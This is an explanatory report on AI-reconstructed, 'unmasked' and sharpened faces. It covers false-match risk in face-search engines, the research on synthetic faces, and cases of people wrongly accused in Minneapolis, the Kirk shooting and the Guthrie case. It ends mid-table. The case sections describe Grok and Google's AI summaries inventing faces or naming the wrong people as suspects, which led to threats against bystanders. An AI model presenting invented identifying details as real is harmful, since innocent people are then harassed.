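A generative model learns from its training photographs which features tend to occur together. It can often infer a person's sex, rough age and ancestry from their eyes, and draw a mouth to match. It can't infer a scar on the chin or a crooked tooth, because the eyes give no clue to either. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, call the result "at best a good guess".

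Suppose one person in 20 has a crooked nose, and nothing in the visible part of the face indicates it. A model that always draws the most likely nose gives everybody a straight one, so it gets the nose wrong for the people whose noses would have helped most to identify them. A model that varies its output might draw a crooked nose on one face in 20, but it would choose those faces at random, so 19 out of 20 of its crooked noses would be on people whose real noses are straight.

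Some face generators have a setting that shows this pull towards the typical. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced Nvidia's StyleGAN, which has a control that trades variety for picture quality. As the user turns it down to zero, every generated face turns into the same "mean" face, roughly the average of the 70,000 training photographs.

Typical features are bad for a search because they make the picture less like the person it is supposed to show and may make it more like many other people.

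### A model of false accusations

The formula for FPIR, 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, gives a rough estimate of how likely an invented face is to match a real person, where N is the number of real people's photographs in the index. The estimate comes from a model with assumed numbers, not from a measurement.

With a billion faces and a false match rate of one in a million, a search returns about 1,000 false matches on average. At a rate of one in a billion, it returns one on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

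| Chance of a false match per comparison | 100 million faces | 1 billion faces | 10 billion faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A false match does no harm until somebody acts on it. Suppose people run 10,000 searches with invented faces on an index of a billion faces. The expected number of wrong accusations is 10,000 times the chance that a search returns a false match, times the share of users with a match who publicly name the top result.

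| Chance of a false match per comparison | 0.1% of users name the top result | 1% do | 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million, or no threshold at all | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 6 | 63 | 632 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 10 | 95 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Tightening the threshold from a false match rate of one in a million to one in a billion removes 99.9% of the false results but only 37% of the accusations, since a user who names the top result needs only one false result to accuse someone. The true reduction may be smaller, because a user might doubt every result on a page of 1,000 different faces but find a single result convincing.

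Users often don't know whether a picture is synthetic. Suppose half the people in genuine uploads are in the index, the hit rate is 90% and the FPIR is 63%. When a search returns matches, they include the right person about 59% of the time. If one upload in five is an invented face, that figure drops to about 49% for users who can't tell which pictures are synthetic.

### What nobody has measured

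Most of the inputs to this model are unknown outside the companies that run the engines. *Synthetic Data and Reverse Image Search* (Ridgway and Malevé, 2024) puts PimEyes's index at more than 900 million images, based on 2020 press reports, while the company's chief executive gave a figure of up to 2.1 billion faces in 2022. An index also counts photographs, not people, so one lookalike with 50 pictures online could account for 50 of the false results. The formula doesn't apply if an engine has no effective threshold or ranks results by something other than similarity.

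The false match rate is just as uncertain. A tester needs about three billion independent comparisons without a false match to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. About 77,500 people form that many pairs, though the pairs are not independent. London's live cameras produced roughly one false alert per five billion comparisons, so such rates seem possible with good watchlist pictures and a strict threshold. At that rate, an invented face would match somebody in an index of a billion about 18% of the time. Pictures from the open web are probably harder to match accurately.

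The share of users who name the top result is a pure guess.

Ridgway and Malevé appear to have run the only direct test of invented faces on a public engine. They took portraits from thispersondoesnotexist.com, which shows a newly generated face on each visit, and uploaded them to PimEyes. The engine returned similar faces, but when they followed the links, they struggled to tell whether the people on those pages were real or synthetic. They published no count of searches, results or real people, so their test shows that a false match can happen but not how often. N × FMR overestimates the number of real people at risk, because some of the false matches for an invented face will be other invented faces.

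PimEyes also makes mistakes with real faces. Michigan Public (2023) published a set of PimEyes results that included pictures of people unconnected with the search.

### Testing the formula on synthetic faces

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) ran the closest laboratory test of the model in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*. For each picture in nine published collections of synthetic faces, they looked for the most similar photograph in four collections of real people. They used five face recognition programs, each with its threshold set at one false match per 1,000 comparisons on a standard set of test photographs.

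In real collections of 494,000 and 4.2 million photographs, at least 99.9% of the synthetic faces had a match, whether or not the developers of the face generator had used those photographs. The formula predicts this, because 494,000 comparisons at a false match rate of one in 1,000 give an average of 494 false matches for each synthetic face.

The formula failed on a smaller collection. Among 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr, it predicts about 70 false matches per search, so nearly every search should return at least one. For one of the synthetic collections, a program called EdgeFace found a match for 97.4% of the faces, but another, IResNet18, found one for only 1.1%. The formula gives 1.1% only if the false match rate is about one in six million, not one in 1,000. A rate measured on one set of photographs can be wrong by a factor of thousands on another, so the model's numbers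 are not reliable forecasts for a particular engine.

The same study suggests that searching with a synthetic face is not unusually dangerous. With one exception, the synthetic faces were generally less similar to their nearest real person than real people were to their nearest stranger. Searching for a real person who is missing from the index would therefore also return strangers, perhaps with higher scores. The difference is that a search with a synthetic face can never find a correct match.

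The researchers also counted how many different people appeared among the ten real photographs closest to each synthetic face. There were usually six to eight, and in most collections one person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of the synthetic faces. Nearly everyone in one of the real collections had at least ten photographs there, so a successful search for a real member could have returned ten photographs of that person. A results page that shows seven different people suggests that the search found no true match, either because the probe is synthetic or because the person in it is missing from the collection.

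### Do invented faces resemble people in the training data?

If a generator learned too much from certain photographs, the faces it produces may look like the people in them. A search using one of those faces would then be more likely to return those people than others.

Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021), in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, looked for this in StyleGAN2, a later version of Nvidia's generator trained on the 70,000 Flickr photographs. They used it to make 70,000 new faces, which they compared with the training photographs using five face recognition programs. ArcFace and SphereFace scored a real face as more similar to a generated face than to another real one. The other three programs did not. At a threshold that gives one false match per 1,000 pairs of real people, ArcFace matched real faces to generated ones at 6.6 times that rate.

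Tinsley and colleagues read this as identity leaking from the training data, and describe the people in that data as 6.6 times as likely to suffer a false match as people outside it. Their comparison can't show that, because every real person in it was in the training data. It varied whether the other face was real or generated. Generated faces might be closer to everybody, since the researchers had turned the variety control halfway down. That would be worse for a face search, because the extra risk would fall on everyone in the index. If a factor of 6.6 held at a false match rate of one in a billion, the chance of a false match in an index of a billion would rise from 63% to 99.9%. But nobody has tested the factor at that rate, and the findings of Borsukiewicz and colleagues, with other generators and programs, suggest the opposite.

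In *This Person (Probably) Exists* (2021), Webster, Rabin and colleagues designed a better test because they controlled who was in the training data. They trained generators on photographs of a known group and produced about 17,000 faces. A separate program then assigned each face to one of 8,631 people, using different photographs of those people. If the program chose one person unusually often, the researchers guessed that this person had been in the training group.

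For one generator trained on 58 people, about 80% of these guesses were right, compared with 0.7% for random guessing. With 880 people in the training group, the guesses were hardly better than chance. But when the researchers trained StyleGAN on a larger group, made up of 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each, 56% of the guesses about those 80 were right, compared with 0.9% by chance. That suggests a celebrity with thousands of pictures in a training set is at more risk than a private person with two, though the generators in this study are old and small by 2026 standards.

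Later work has found individual cases in newer collections. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared the faces in six synthetic collections with the real photographs used to make them, and found that some generated pictures exposed information from the real ones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared whole synthetic identities as well as single pictures. In three of the nine collections they studied, the invented people were closer to real people than real people are to one another. In the worst, CemiFace, five of the 55 pictures of each invented person were copies of real photographs, and the resemblance remained when the researchers left those five out.

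Synthetic faces need not resemble the people in the training data. In *FaceKit* (2026), researchers generated faces of patients with rare diseases, whose photographs are especially sensitive, and checked 4,746 of these faces with three recognition programs. A synthetic face was no more likely to match a training patient than a real photograph of someone with the same syndrome was.

### Removing a mask

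After an AI-"unmasked" picture of a US federal agent led people to the wrong man, Cooper and Farid tested how well ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could reconstruct covered faces. They removed the lower half of 400 portraits and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to restore all of them and Grok to restore 80. They compared the results with the originals using ArcFace, which scores similarity from −1 to 1. Two ordinary photographs of one person averaged 0.71, and photographs of two people of the same sex and race averaged 0.04. The restored faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini. These scores overstate how well the models did, because the upper half of each restored face came from the photograph it was compared with.

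For a more realistic test, the researchers used press photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks and compared the reconstructed faces with the senators' official portraits. At a threshold of one false match per million comparisons, 52.3% of the reconstructions failed to match the right senator, while almost no pairs of ordinary photographs failed. At a very lax threshold of one false match in 100, 8.1% of the reconstructions still failed. Senators' faces may be easier to reconstruct than most people's, because the models were probably trained on many pictures of them.

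These are one-to-one comparisons, and a search of the web is much harder. As a rough estimate, if strangers' scores follow a bell curve around 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the highest score among a billion strangers will be about 0.52. An ordinary second photograph, at 0.71, would usually beat that. The unmasked senators averaged 0.41 with ChatGPT and 0.37 with Gemini, so the top result would be the right senator for roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's reconstructions and fewer than one in ten of Gemini's, and a stranger for the rest. The estimate extends the bell curve far beyond the data that Cooper and Farid fitted it to, and it assumes that a reconstructed face is no closer to strangers than a real one is, which they did not test.

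The result also varies from one attempt to the next. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same photograph of one senator 100 times, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. At the one-in-a-million threshold, roughly half of those pictures would have matched him. Gemini's 100 attempts at one face scored between 0.21 and 0.36, and none would have matched. A user who doesn't like the first search results can generate another face and get another set of strangers, but can't tell which face is closest to the real one.

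### Sharpening a blurred face

Sharpening is the hardest case to judge because the evidence conflicts. A blurred picture still holds some information about the person, and a model might convert that information into a form the recognition software handles better.

*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that enhancement raised recognition accuracy on degraded faces by 55.4 percentage points. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) shows five faces from real camera footage as illustrations, which don't establish an error rate. The software matched three of them to the wrong person before enhancement and all five to the right person afterwards.

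Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, found that turning the face to the front in every picture made recognition less accurate. They built line-ups of six faces from a collection of 491,414 web photographs. Each line-up held another photograph of the target and the five faces that the recognition software rated most like the target. ArcFace picked the right face in 89.5% of the untreated line-ups, but in only 43% to 80% after the researchers turned the faces to the front with one of two programs and, in some versions of the test, sharpened them. The treated pictures often looked better to people.

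When another program chose which pictures to treat, accuracy rose 3.3 points to 92.8%. Treatment rescued 31.9% of the line-ups that had failed (10.5% of the total), which accounts for the whole gain. That is probably a best case, because a real investigator cannot know which searches have failed.

These line-ups always included the right person, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show how often a sharpened face matches a stranger when the right person is missing. An enhancement program could raise both the hit rate and the false match rate, and an investigator would notice only the correct matches.

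Researchers who build these tools acknowledge the problem. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) describes a system that restores surveillance faces before searching for them. The paper's term for the added fine detail is "hallucination", and the system starts from a partly restored picture to reduce the risk that the face becomes someone else's. *HDRFace* (2026) presents another restoration method and shows cases in which the blur had already destroyed the features that distinguish the person. Several faces would then fit the blurred picture equally well, and a better model could not determine which one was in front of the camera.

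The software can produce better results when it also gets clear photographs of the same person. With them, the method in *IConFace* (2026) preserved 160 of 167 distinctive traits, such as a pattern of moles on a cheek. This is useful for repairing a family album, but investigators don't have such photographs of an unknown suspect.

General-purpose image editors cause the same loss by accident. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) tested current models on about 300 people. To test restoration, the researchers blurred, shrank or darkened clean photographs and compared each result with the original. Faces looked less like the right person when the damage was severe, the face was small in the picture or a user made several edits in a row. All three are common in pictures that circulate online. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells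 a product meant to fix this problem, so they have an interest in finding it, but their results agree with Norman and Farid's.

### Faces drawn from DNA, skulls and descriptions

DNA contains information about a face, but so far nobody can read much of it. Sero, Zaidi and colleagues (2019), in *Facial recognition from DNA using face-to-DNA classifiers*, report that faces predicted from DNA mostly reflect sex and ancestry. They warn that a single predicted picture could show a face too average to belong to a real person, or could resemble someone unconnected to the crime under investigation.

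Given a DNA sample, the researchers' software scored 3D scans of real faces by how well each one fitted the sample's sex, ancestry and other traits. In a test on 296 people of European descent, the right face was in the top 1%, or about three faces, for 22 people and in the top 10% for 167 (56%). In an index of a billion faces, the top 10% would be 100 million people. The test was also generous because it used participants' self-reported age, height and weight instead of estimating them from DNA. The researchers "strongly advise against" treating the single best match as the person.

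*Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images* (2021) reports that linking public face photographs to DNA records was much less successful than earlier work had suggested, even under the assumption that every face had a match in the records.

A skull gives more information about the shape of a face. *Recognizability of Demographically Altered Computerized Facial Approximations* (Parks and Monson, 2023), a study from the FBI Laboratory, used head scans of 26 living African American men. Software built a face from each skull, using average tissue depths for the man's sex and ancestry, and the researchers searched for it among 6,159 photographs, mostly of other people. The right man was among the first 50 candidates 62% of the time. The gallery held about 1,000 men of African descent, so a face that conveyed only sex and ancestry would have put him there about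 5% of the time.

The 62% rate depends on correct assumptions about the dead person's sex and ancestry. It fell to 50% when the researchers told the software that the same skulls came from African American women, and to 27% when they told it that the skulls came from Hispanic men. Each of those searches still returned 50 candidates. Parks and Monson also cite an earlier test with faces that artists had modelled in clay, in which the right person was among the first 50 candidates in one of 48 attempts. In all these searches the right person was in the gallery. The first 50 of 6,159 faces are the top 0.8%, which would be eight million faces in an index of a billion.

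A picture made from a witness's description may contain even less identifying information. If a description such as "thin man in his twenties with a narrow face" fits one person in 50, it fits 20 million people in an index of a billion. The model has to invent the rest of the face, so if the user searches with a second picture made from the same description, the engine will probably return different strangers.

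## How have AI-made faces led to accusations against real people?

On 7 January 2026, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting. The agent wore a mask over the lower half of his face, and federal officials did not name him.

Within hours, users of the social network X uploaded frames of the video to Grok, a chatbot built into the site, and asked it to remove the mask, and Grok drew a complete face. Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, found one user who said he had asked Grok to do this, and another who presented such a picture as showing the killer and asked whether anyone had seen him. One post with an AI-made face drew more than a million views, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026).

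By that night, the face had been linked to the name Steve Grove. A Facebook post described by Thompson (2026) in *Fact Check* paired the name with the face and urged readers to demand that the county prosecutor charge him.

Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke one Thursday to find his Facebook pages full of accusations. He told a local newspaper that he never goes by "Steve", does not work for ICE and has 20 inches of hair. He and his family received threats. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal, according to Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*.

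The other target was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main newspaper in Minneapolis. His name is also Steve Grove, which was enough to make him a target whether or not he looked like the picture. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) quotes one post that read "Let's find his address and whole history" and reports that thousands more followed. An X account with over 155,000 followers accused him and the paper of complicity in the shooting.

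The Star Tribune identified the agent that same Thursday as Jonathan Ross. The homeland security secretary had said that a car dragged the agent in June, and court records of such an incident named Ross. The identification didn't depend on what his face looked like.

Fact-checkers quickly debunked the picture. Duke found no footage of the agent without a mask, but did find video of him masked, standing in the same place and making the same pointing gesture. Tuquero traced the pictures to frames from one bystander's video. There were several versions of the "unmasked" face, some showing the man smiling and others showing him with both hands on his phone.

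That week, Hany Farid, the Berkeley digital forensics researcher who later co-wrote the test of mask removal on US senators, said in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* that these tools tend to invent facial details, so a picture can be sharp and still be useless for identifying anyone. He also told the Associated Press' *FACT FOCUS* (2026) that enhancement had been unreliable in his own tests under much better conditions, and that neither AI nor any other technique could recover the identity of someone with half their face hidden.

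### Where did the name come from?

Nobody has established how the name Steve Grove became attached to the picture. NPR, the Associated Press and Thompson all looked at the case within days and said the origin was unclear.

One theory is that somebody ran the invented face through a face-search engine. Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation, told the publisher that this was the likely explanation, according to Hillis. Gizmodo wrote that people "appear to be" running the fakes through face recognition and getting false matches, but gave no example. The best evidence is that the gun-shop owner does resemble the AI-made face, as Tuquero noted. A search could have matched him despite his 20 inches of hair, because he served in the Army National Guard until 2023 and older pictures may show him with short hair.

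The likeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because we would expect to find one even if the name came first. Suppose 100 American men are called Steve or Steven Grove, and each has a one in 30 chance of looking like the picture to a casual viewer. Someone who started with the name and looked for a face to fit it would then have about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

Two details make it somewhat less likely that the name came from a face search. An engine such as PimEyes returns pages from which the user has to read a name, and pages about the gun-shop owner would presumably have called him Steven, the name he uses. It would also be a coincidence for a search of the whole web to produce a name shared by the publisher of the city's newspaper. Gizmodo suggested that the publisher may be where the claim began. The newspaper blamed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", which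 would also explain the choice of name, but it published no evidence of one.

A screenshot of search results from the evening of 7 January, or an account from the person who first posted the name, would settle the matter. Repeating the search now would prove little, because news sites have since published the invented face and the gun-shop owner's name on the same pages, and a search engine could return him because of those pages.

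The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, is suitably cautious in describing Grok's pictures as having "purportedly" triggered the harassment. The pictures certainly supplied the face for the rumour, but the case does not show that a face-search engine produced the name.

### Has anyone documented the whole chain?

No known news report from 2026 documents every step from a synthetic face, through a face search, to a named innocent person. The closest recorded example is a project that deliberately carries out the first two steps and, by its own account, checks the third.

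ICE List, a website run from the Netherlands by the Irish activist Dominick Skinner, publishes the names of immigration officers. According to Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, the group takes screenshots of masked officers from videos of raids, and an AI model guesses what each officer looks like without the mask. Volunteers run these images through face search engines such as PimEyes, which often turn up social media profiles. Skinner said this had helped identify at least 20 masked officers, and that the model needs only 35% of the face to be visible.

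He also said that about 60% of the results are wrong, and that volunteers verify each one by another process before posting a name. If the 20 officers were the correct 40%, there were about 50 results, and about 30 pointed to people who had nothing to do with the raids. The 60% is Skinner's estimate, and it can only include errors his volunteers noticed. ICE did not comment on the accuracy of his identifications.

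The number of innocent people named on the site depends on how volunteers check the matches. If they only compared the faces again and, like the reviewer in the earlier example, approved 75% of correct matches and 25% of false ones, they would publish about 15 right names and seven or eight wrong ones, so a third of the names would be wrong.

A check that doesn't use the face would work far better. In *Reverse Palantir*, Manríquez (2026) reports that a government employee gave Skinner details of roughly 4,500 immigration staff in mid-January 2026. That is about one American adult in 60,000, so a stranger whom PimEyes returned by mistake would almost never be on the list, and finding the name there would be strong evidence that the match was right. Manríquez says that the group compares its results with public databases and social media accounts, but not how strict the comparison is. Many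 of the site's names come from sources other than face searches, such as hotel staff who send in guest lists or baristas who photograph the names on coffee cups.

Skinner's claim about the 35% seems to contradict Farid's view that half a face is not enough, but Skinner's own error rate is closer to what Farid would predict. Leads that are wrong three times in five can still be useful to a careful group, but as far as anyone knows, the people in Minneapolis who passed on the name Steve Grove did not check it.

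### "Enhanced" suspects

AI-sharpened photographs had also interfered with a murder investigation four months before the Minneapolis shooting. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot at a Utah university on 10 September 2025, and the next day the FBI published two blurry photographs of a person of interest. Social media users then used AI tools to sharpen them.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, posted one of the AI-altered images of the Charlie Kirk shooting suspect on Facebook, calling it a "much clearer image of the suspect". The tool had added a watch and distorted the flag on the man's shirt, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. DW noticed a meaningless symbol on his cap. After the post had been shared more than 1,000 times, the office added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced, but refused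 to take it down, saying that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts. When another user asked Grok to improve the quality, the man in the resulting image looked like Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, according to PolitiFact.

An enhanced picture can also help the real suspect avoid being identified. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief in California, told FOX 13 that people might not call the police if the man they suspected didn't match the fake that everybody was sharing. Police arrested Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from southern Utah. That region includes Washington County, so the sheriff's office there was showing the altered face to some of the people most likely to know him. One enhanced picture made the suspect look much older than 22. After the arrest, some users put the AI-made faces next to Robinson's and argued that the police had the wrong man.

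Innocent people did get named in the Kirk case, but through mistakes in AI-written text, not through enhanced photographs or face searches. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect. By the time Grok generated a correction, posts with the wrong person's face and name were spreading on X. Google's AI summaries wrongly described the last man to ask Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for.

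In February 2026, an AI-made face and an accusation against a real person also appeared in the same case. Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of a television presenter, had gone missing from her home in Arizona, and the FBI released pictures of a masked figure at her door. Gizmodo's *World’s Dumbest People Think They Can Solve the Nancy Guthrie Ransom Case* (2026) reports that users asked Grok to remove the mask, and that one posted the result with the comment "Better than nothing". Later that month, amateur detectives decided that the masked figure was a Tucson teacher. According to Newser's *Teacher Vilified by Online Sherlocks in Guthrie Case* (2026), they pointed out that he played in a band with Guthrie's son-in-law and had decades-old convictions for minor offences. They also cited something about his eyes, the part of the masked figure's face that the camera had recorded. Nothing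 reported so far connects the accusation to Grok's picture.

A man was also wrongly accused after federal agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis on 24 January. *Social media posts misidentify Alex Pretti shooter as Evan Kilgore* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an Instagram post with over 45,000 views that gave the man's name and a photo as the killer's. He was at home in Ohio at the time. AI-made faces of the agents were also circulating, and one drew over 680,000 views, according to a summary of a Slate article. However, the fact-check does not trace the man's name to an AI-made face.

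### Portraits published by the police

Bueermann rejected the comparison between AI-enhanced photographs and police sketches. One difference is that a pencil sketch is obviously a drawing, so nobody mistakes it for a photograph of the culprit. Police in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, have instead published lifelike AI-generated portraits of suspects, one in April 2025 after an attempted kidnapping and another that November after a shooting. Both cases were still open late that year, and neither portrait had led to an arrest, according to Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated ‘Mugshots’ to Sketch Crime Suspects*.

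The artist, Mike Bonasera, still interviews the witness and draws a sketch by hand, but he then gives the sketch to ChatGPT. Bonasera told KJZZ that the first result "made my jaw drop" (*Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI*, 2025). In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches*, he says he then tells the software to make the man older, or the chin wider, until the witness says that's the guy. The department told Phoenix New Times that the AI only sharpens the final product.

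An AI model that turns a witness's sketch into a realistic portrait has to invent whatever the sketch leaves out. The witness can reject a face that looks wrong, but only if she remembers the real one well enough to notice. Suppose the portrait she approves would fit one man in 1,000. In a metropolitan area with two million men, it would fit 2,000 of them, and because it looks like a photograph, their neighbours may be surer than they should be that they recognise the suspect. Still, a neighbour who calls the police may also have information that a face-search engine lacks, such as that the man was out that night or drives the right car.

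Showing a witness one realistic AI-made face after another until she endorses one may also damage her memory, just as mugshots can. If police later put a man who resembles the face she endorsed in a line-up, she may pick him because she remembers that face.

Bryan Schwartz, a law professor who studies police use of AI, knew of no other US department making suspect pictures this way, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). In a milder case, police in League City, Texas, used AI design software to clear up a blurry booking photograph of a woman arrested for retail theft, then sent it to the press. Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* reports that the department began to review how it uses AI after questions from the public. The police already knew who the woman was, so the picture could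 not lead to the wrong person being named. But if a force stored such a picture in its face-recognition gallery, later searches would compare suspects with partly invented features.

### Searches run on sketches and edited photographs

Police were searching with altered faces before chatbots could draw them. A 2019 study from Georgetown University's law school, cited by Ng, found that US police departments ran face recognition searches for suspects using digitally edited pictures and artists' sketches. At least half a dozen departments permitted searches on sketches at the time. Judging by the test with clay models, such searches rarely find the right person.

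A search with a lifelike portrait could be more misleading than one with a drawing. Software may fail to find a face in a pencil drawing, or give it only low scores, so the operator has some warning. A picture that looks like a photograph is less likely to produce these warning signs. Anybody, not just the police, can copy a published portrait and upload it to PimEyes. No such case has come to light. In January 2026, NIST (2026) posted a reference document for examiners and system users on the risks of applying generative AI to faces meant for face recognition.

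### Who made the picture, and who supplied the name?

| Case | Who made the picture | Who supplied a name | What spread it | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Kirk, September 2025 | Users, with Grok | Grok, in separate text posts | X and a sheriff's Facebook page | The arrest, a later Grok post and a note on the sheriff's post |
| Minneapolis, January 2026 | Users, with Grok and other tools | Unknown | X, Facebook and Reddit | Court records that led reporters to the real agent, and fact-checks |
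| Nancy Guthrie, February 2026 | Users, with Grok | Amateur detectives, for reasons unrelated to the AI picture | Social media and livestreams | The teacher's own account in the press |
| ICE List, since 2025 | An AI model run by a partner group | Volunteers, from PimEyes results | The project's website | The volunteers' own check before they publish |
| Goodyear, 2025 | A police artist, with ChatGPT | Nobody, as far as is known | Police appeals to the public | Nothing yet |

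The Minneapolis rumour was corrected unusually quickly because a court file happened to describe the agent's earlier injury. The correction still came too late for the gun-shop owner's Facebook account, and the newspaper that published the right name was then accused of hiding the truth. In the Guthrie case, the FBI had no suspect when the pictures spread, so the teacher could deny the accusation but could not point to the real suspect. Anyone in Phoenix who happens to look like one of Goodyear's portraits would have the same problem while the case stays open.

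## Which safeguards reduce wrongful identification?

Several police forces that arrested the wrong person after a face search already had a rule that should have prevented the arrest. The report that gave Detroit detectives Robert Williams's name carried a warning in capital letters that the result was only a lead. In Florida, the Pinellas sheriff's office trains users of its face search system never to treat results as matches, but an officer still arrested Robert Dillon. A safeguard's effect therefore depends on what it requires and on whether people follow it when they are short of time or leads.

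### A stricter threshold that lasted a month

Raising the match threshold keeps more strangers off the candidate list. British police raised it in 2024 and lowered it again within weeks, according to police documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review by the National Physical Laboratory that the Police National Database was more likely to return wrong faces for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

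The public found out more than a year later. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told her office. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

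The 56% and 14% figures count searches that returned anyone, so they don't show how many culprits the stricter setting missed. If every match at the stricter setting was right, two further assumptions give a rough range for that number.

If the pictures were as sharp as the laboratory's, the stricter setting would have found about 92% of the people who were in the database, and the looser one 99%. The looser setting would then have found the right person in about 15 of every 100 searches, compared with about 14 with the stricter one, and returned only strangers in about 41. If the pictures were so poor that the stricter setting found only half as many people as the looser one, the looser setting would have found the right person in 28 of every 100 searches, compared with 14 with the stricter one, and returned only strangers in another 28.

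Police in England and Wales ran about 250,000 searches in 2024. At that volume, the stricter setting would have lost roughly 2,700 to 35,000 correct results a year and removed 70,000 to 100,000 lists containing only strangers. The council could narrow these ranges by following up a random sample of the searches that return someone only at the looser setting. Without this check, the complaint about lost leads is weak evidence, because software that returned faces at random would also produce many leads.

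Missing a murderer does more harm than missing a shoplifter, so a police force could keep the strict threshold for routine searches and allow the looser one for serious crimes, with a trained examiner to review the results.

### Which setting do British police use now?

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below reached that rate. At 0.80, the results differed significantly by sex, skin colour and age, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

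Figures from a later police inspection also suggest a loose setting. *Facial recognition technology* (Candelario, 2026), a blog post for the face-comparison company CaraComp, reports that British police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. If the culprit was in the database in 15% of all searches, about a fifth of the searches with a match included the right person. If he was there in half of all searches, about two-thirds did. The rise from 56% to 74% could come from a lower threshold, a larger database, different pictures or a different way of counting.

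In 2025 the inspectors recommended that forces search the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The extra searches will catch some culprits whom detectives would otherwise have missed. But some will be for people with no police photograph, and if the match setting is loose, those searches return photographs of other people.

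### What the new algorithm changes

Replacing the algorithm can reduce false matches without missing more culprits. The Police National Database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its upgrades have improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. The Home Office chose to buy Idemia's algorithm for a new national service.

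The National Physical Laboratory found thresholds at which Idemia's algorithm made no false matches and missed no true ones in its test. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test concludes that police can use the algorithm with high accuracy and no significant differences between groups. But the testers used good photographs and a gallery about a hundredth the size of the national one. With blurred footage, the scores of strangers and culprits may overlap again, and police would have to choose, as in 2024, between more false matches and more missed culprits.

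The same police chiefs would also choose the new system's threshold. In March 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026)). The government has promised £26 million for the new system. Jones said police would test it in the coming months and that the results would inform decisions about a rollout. The Home Office plans to monitor accuracy and fairness in use, but leaves later changes to the settings to the police. Publishing the threshold and the reason for each change would have made the 2024 reversal much harder to hide.

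### Why "only a lead" fails

British police must treat a result from the national database as intelligence, not evidence. A trained user and an investigating officer must both look at the match and pursue "additional lines of enquiry" before anyone acts on it. The rule sets no standard for what those enquiries must find. An officer who shows the matched photograph to a witness has pursued an additional line of enquiry, although the witness is judging the same likeness that produced the match.

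According to Candelario, the inspectors found that some officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. The council's documents listed no reported wrongful arrests from the national database as of November 2025, but that is weak reassurance because the records are incomplete. About 216,000 searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. If police wrongly questioned or arrested someone after one in 1,000 of those, that would be about 216 cases.

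American arrests show what officers have accepted as support for a match:

| Person | What police took as support | What showed that it was somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | A consultant's choice, based on the same video | He was driving home from work outside Detroit |
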